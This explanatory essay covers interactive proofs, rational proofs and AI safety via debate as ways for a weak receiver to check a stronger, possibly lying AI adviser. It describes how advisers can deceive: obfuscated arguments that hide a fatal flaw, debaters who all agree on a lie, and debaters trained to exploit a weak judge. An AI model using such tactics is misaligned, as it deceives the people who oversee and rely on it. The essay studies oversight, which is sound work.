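Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with far more. In an *interactive proof*, a weak *verifier* questions a powerful *prover* who may be lying. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but the verifier rejects a false one with high probability whatever the prover says, a property called *soundness*. Receivers in economists' models have to work out what the sender is likely to do, whereas a verifier chooses her questions so that she doesn't need to know.

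### Catching a liar with a coin

A *graph* is a set of points with lines joining some of them, like a map of a computer network. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose an AI adviser claims that two graphs with 50 points each are not isomorphic. The adviser could prove the opposite claim by showing the receiver a relabelling that works, but to check this one by trying every relabelling, the receiver would have to try about 3 × 10⁶⁴ of them.

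Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a receiver to check an adviser's claim that two graphs are not isomorphic. The receiver secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels at random and shows the adviser the result. She then asks which graph she started from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, an adviser with enough computing power can always tell. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the adviser can only guess and is right half the time. If she repeats the test 20 times with new random choices, a lying adviser passes every round with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

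The receiver's hidden coin limits how often a false claim can pass, so she doesn't need a prior over graphs, a theory of the adviser's aims or an equilibrium. Suppose that acting on the claim is at least as good as her default if the claim is true, and costs her $1 million if it is false. If she acts only when the adviser passes all 20 rounds, listening costs her at most about 95 cents on average. This is almost the whole no-loss guarantee, and it holds whatever the adviser does and however rarely such claims are true.

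A weak receiver is not guaranteed to benefit from being able to check a strong adviser's claims, because the adviser can refuse to take part or choose which true claims to prove. For example, an adviser could sell a client an unsound fund by revealing two true facts and proving both. The client would be safer if she chose the claim herself and asked for a proof that the fund was sound.

### Checking a calculation she could not do

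*IP* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast verifier can settle by questioning an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP is the same as *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, however long it takes. The claims a receiver can check in this way therefore include claims about perfect play in board games of limited length, and claims that require counting a huge number of possibilities.

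The buyer with the company's certificate had to count how many combinations of 40 facts met the inspector's 100 requirements. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised a method that lets an adviser do the counting and prove the total to the buyer.

For example, suppose x and y are the answers to two questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the only requirement is that at least one answer is yes. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 for the three combinations that meet this requirement and 0 for the one that doesn't. It can also be calculated for other values of x and y.

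The adviser falsely claims that all four qualify. The buyer asks for a formula in x that gives the total over both values of y. The true formula is x + 1, which equals 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, for a total of 3. To get a total of 4, the adviser has to send a false formula, such as the constant 2. The buyer then picks a value of x at random between 1 and a million. The two formulas agree only at x = 1, so the adviser's formula almost certainly gives a false value, which the adviser then has to defend. The buyer repeats the step for y and computes x + y − xy herself at the two values she picked. She fails to catch the false claim at most about twice in a million attempts.

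For the real certificate, the adviser sends about 4,000 numbers over 40 rounds. The calculations use remainders after division by a large prime to keep the numbers manageable. If the buyer picks from about four trillion values, a lie goes undetected at most about once in a billion attempts. She can check two totals this way and divide one by the other to get her posterior.

The adviser has then done the receiver's Bayesian reasoning for her, without her having to trust it. But if her prior over the combinations is poor, her posterior will be too. The prover in Shamir's theorem also has unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has.

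### Paying for correct answers

In a *rational proof*, which Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali introduced in 2012, the receiver pays the adviser by a rule that makes the correct answer the most profitable. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) bases such payments on a *proper scoring rule*, which pays a forecaster most on average for reporting the true probabilities.

Suppose the adviser tells the buyer what share of combinations qualify. She draws one combination at random and checks it, counting 1 if it qualifies and 0 if it doesn't. She then pays the adviser $1 minus the squared difference between this result and the reported share. A false report lowers the adviser's average payment by the square of its error. If 30% qualify and it reports 50%, it loses 4 cents on average.

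This takes much less work than an interactive proof, but it protects her only from advisers who care enough about the payment. If the adviser earns a $1,000 commission from the lie, she has to offer up to $25,000 to make honesty more profitable. She therefore needs to know roughly how much the adviser could gain by lying.

An adviser also loses very little money for a small error. Miscounting by one combination in a trillion loses it less than 10⁻²⁴ dollars, though a yes-or-no answer might depend on that one combination. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) considers a lazy prover (the adviser), who answers correctly only if the payment rises by some minimum amount. It measures a scheme by its *utility gap*, the payment a prover loses by giving the wrong answer.

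### When the answer depends on human judgement

All these checks require a mathematically exact question. Whether a clause in a contract is fair depends on human judgement, which computer scientists model as a *black box* that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false when the calculation can consult a black box. The buyer's method fails because it relies on the value of a formula at a point such as x = 417,205, and nobody can say how a person would judge a clause with a fairness value of 417,205.

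*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single adviser but requires the conclusion to be *robust*, meaning it still holds if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it change. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 judgements and would hold even if up to 5% of them were wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than 5% must be wrong, so a receiver who checks 100 at random has a better than 99% chance of finding a mistake. The paper's protocols also handle the harder case in which later questions depend on earlier answers, although the most efficient protocols are secure only against advisers with limited computing power.

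Many important documents aren't robust in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions because of a misplaced comma. A receiver who checks 100 random passages in a 10,000-passage contract would miss a single bad one 99% of the time, so to find it they need someone who knows where to look.

### Debate between two advisers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI system to check the first one's claims. The two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, each trying only to win. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

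Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. Her opponent, Bob, asks her for the count in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. They keep halving the range this way until, after about 20 halvings, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and test that one number.

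Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle every question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the computation uses a black box. The judge doesn't need a prior or a model of either debater, but must judge the last step correctly.

Debate needs an opponent who can find the lie and wants to reveal it. *How to Avoid Debate* says it may be unrealistic to assume that the debaters are equally able, that they have proper incentives and that one of them is honest. Irving and colleagues hope that competition will produce honesty. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

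### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can always find Alice's lie because he knows every count. But Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports experiments in which dishonest human debaters could often build arguments whose fatal error was very hard to find. They call these *obfuscated arguments*.

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false. To win, he has to say which. That is easy for 8,051, but nobody knows a fast way to do it for the product of two primes hundreds of digits long. Alice can make her argument about such a number without knowing which claim is false.

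A correct argument can also be long and complicated, so the judge can't rule against Alice for that alone. But ruling against Bob whenever he fails to find an error would reward every obfuscated argument.

In *doubly-efficient debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by having one debater, Alice, write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Her opponent, Bob, picks one step that he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

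Because people's judgements vary, Alice may also have to predict them. In one example, she excludes a study from a review of the evidence on caffeine and learning, and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters vote, and she loses if her prediction is too far off. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's answers, but not with the length of the argument. With the constants printed in the protocol, settling one dispute takes about 20 million ratings even if K is 1, so the method isn't practical as it stands.

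This version of debate works only for arguments that people could check in full given enough time. It allows their judgements to vary, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Alice give a shorter argument and changes Bob's task from finding the false claim to estimating the probability that each claim is true. If he knows that one of her ten claims is false but not which, he can give each a 90% chance of being true and say that exactly one is false. Alice then has to pick a claim and say whether his probability for it is too high or too low. Since she can't find the false claim either, she will probably pick a true one, for which 90% is only 10 points too low. If she splits that claim into ten more, Bob's error falls to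 about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gets very little reward for obfuscation.

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice by giving low probabilities to true claims. She is sure to win only if she knows the answer to every claim she makes and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a small constant. Suppose two-thirds of studies show that a drug works. Overturning this majority requires reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead needs all of its 100 supporting claims to be true, ρ is 100.

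The protocol rejects true arguments that aren't stable, which makes it less useful but safer. It also requires Bob to do more work than Alice. With ten claims at each level, the bound on his extra work includes a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. The judge checks only one small claim at the end, but the theorem assumes that this judgement is correct.

Its guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, so an adviser could be wrong about a rare but important question and still do well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a related proposal, says that a developer would have to show that the remaining errors couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome. That would be hard to show for a single irreversible decision.

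### When more debaters make things worse

A receiver might hope that more debaters will make it safer. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies a judge who adds up the evidence for each answer without asking why the debaters chose it. Every debater knows which of two possible answers is right. They announce their answers in turn, after hearing the earlier ones. If they disagree, each presents evidence for many rounds, and the judge picks the answer with more support. A randomly chosen debater who gave that answer wins a prize. The debaters also care slightly about whether the judge is right.

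| | Even number of debaters | Odd number of debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Truth slightly easier to argue for, debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong | All tell the truth | All lie |
| Truth slightly harder to argue for, debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right | All lie | All tell the truth |

If two debaters disagree, each answer has one advocate, so the answer that is easier to argue for wins. Both debaters therefore choose that answer from the start. With three debaters, the answer with two advocates wins. If the first two disagree, the third decides the outcome, and his choice depends on whether he wants the judge to be right. The others foresee this and give the answer he would have chosen.

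The debaters always agree, so there is no debate, and the judge hears the same answer from all of them, whether or not it is true. This result depends on the differences being slight, because one honest debater could beat two liars if the truth were more than twice as easy to argue for. Still, it shows that adding a debater can hurt a judge who only counts evidence.

### Experiments with weaker judges

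Irving and colleagues tested debate on a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested debate as a way of revealing facts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies also found that debate helps when the debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see. When the judge sees everything, debate doesn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. An adviser that reasons better than the receiver but has the same facts is closer to this second situation.

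Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people who were not experts on the topics. In the main experiment, each participant chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. In a comparison condition, a single AI system argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong.

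| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% | 0.028 |
| People | One AI system argues for one answer | 51% | 49% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 46% | 65% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% | 0.068 |

People gained from hearing both sides but not from hearing only one, much like the quiz takers who faced a single persuader. The debates helped correct false beliefs, but they didn't make people reliable judges. The exact percentages for debate fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before and 53 after. Someone guessing at random would get half right on average, and would get 53 or more right about one time in eleven.

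The weighted vote did better, but discussion within a group can lead members away from the right answer. When several copies of the same language model deliberated, a minority with the right answer dropped it more often than a minority with a wrong answer switched to the right one. The opposite happened in groups of different models.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a setup in which the judge heard only from the proposer. They scored the judges on how well they identified both correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairings of models, adding the second copy raised the score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because judges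 accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no clear difference in the other two.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also did much less checking once a critic had spoken, treating its opinion as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theory, in which the step the receiver checks herself protects her. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added almost nothing.

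Neither experiment had a superhuman debater. Elasky and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which debate did better than other oversight methods at a fixed gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

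### Moral, philosophical and long-range questions

These methods protect a receiver only if the adviser can break its claim into steps she can check. Suppose a legislator asks an AI adviser whether her country should make large sacrifices now for people who will live in two hundred years. She can check the costs and the arithmetic, but the answer also depends on a forecast that nobody alive will see tested, and on how much future people matter.

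Debate could plausibly still help the legislator. Irving and colleagues point out that a person can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without understanding every word. Similarly, the legislator can see that an adviser has applied a moral principle to one case and ignored it in another, even if she has never studied philosophy. Doubly-efficient debate also aims at the answer people would reach after carefully examining the whole argument, which anyone who thinks careful reflection is the right standard for moral questions could accept. If nobody can settle the question, a debater can win by admitting this and showing why.

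But Irving and colleagues concede that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. The judge in the prime-counting debate can calculate the answer to the last step, whereas the last step in a moral debate may be whether a particular sacrifice is unfair. If the legislator's intuition is wrong, the debater who agrees with it wins. Asking more people won't correct the mistake if they share it.

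Some philosophical arguments lead through many small, plausible steps to a conclusion that almost everyone rejects. The legislator may be sure that one of the steps is wrong but unable to say which. She may have no way to tell whether the argument is obfuscated or is a sound argument for a surprising truth.

Long-range forecasts often fail the stability requirement. Suppose a forecast needs ten things to happen in sequence, each with a 90% chance if the earlier ones happen. The chance that all ten happen is 35%. If each estimate could be five points too high or too low, the combined chance could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. No judge can settle a five-point disagreement about events a century away, so prover-estimator debate would probably reject the forecast even if it were right.

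The adviser might also rely on concepts the legislator lacks. A judge who had never heard of energy could examine one perpetual-motion machine after another without seeing why they must all fail. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a debater would have to convince the judge that an unfamiliar way of reasoning is sound, and that this might be impossible.

The legislator could use debate for the factual parts of her question and make the moral judgement herself. This seems the most defensible use of debate, since the strongest objections concern steps with no independent check. But she would also need to decide which parts are factual and how they fit together. If she leaves those decisions to the adviser, it can bias them without anyone checking.
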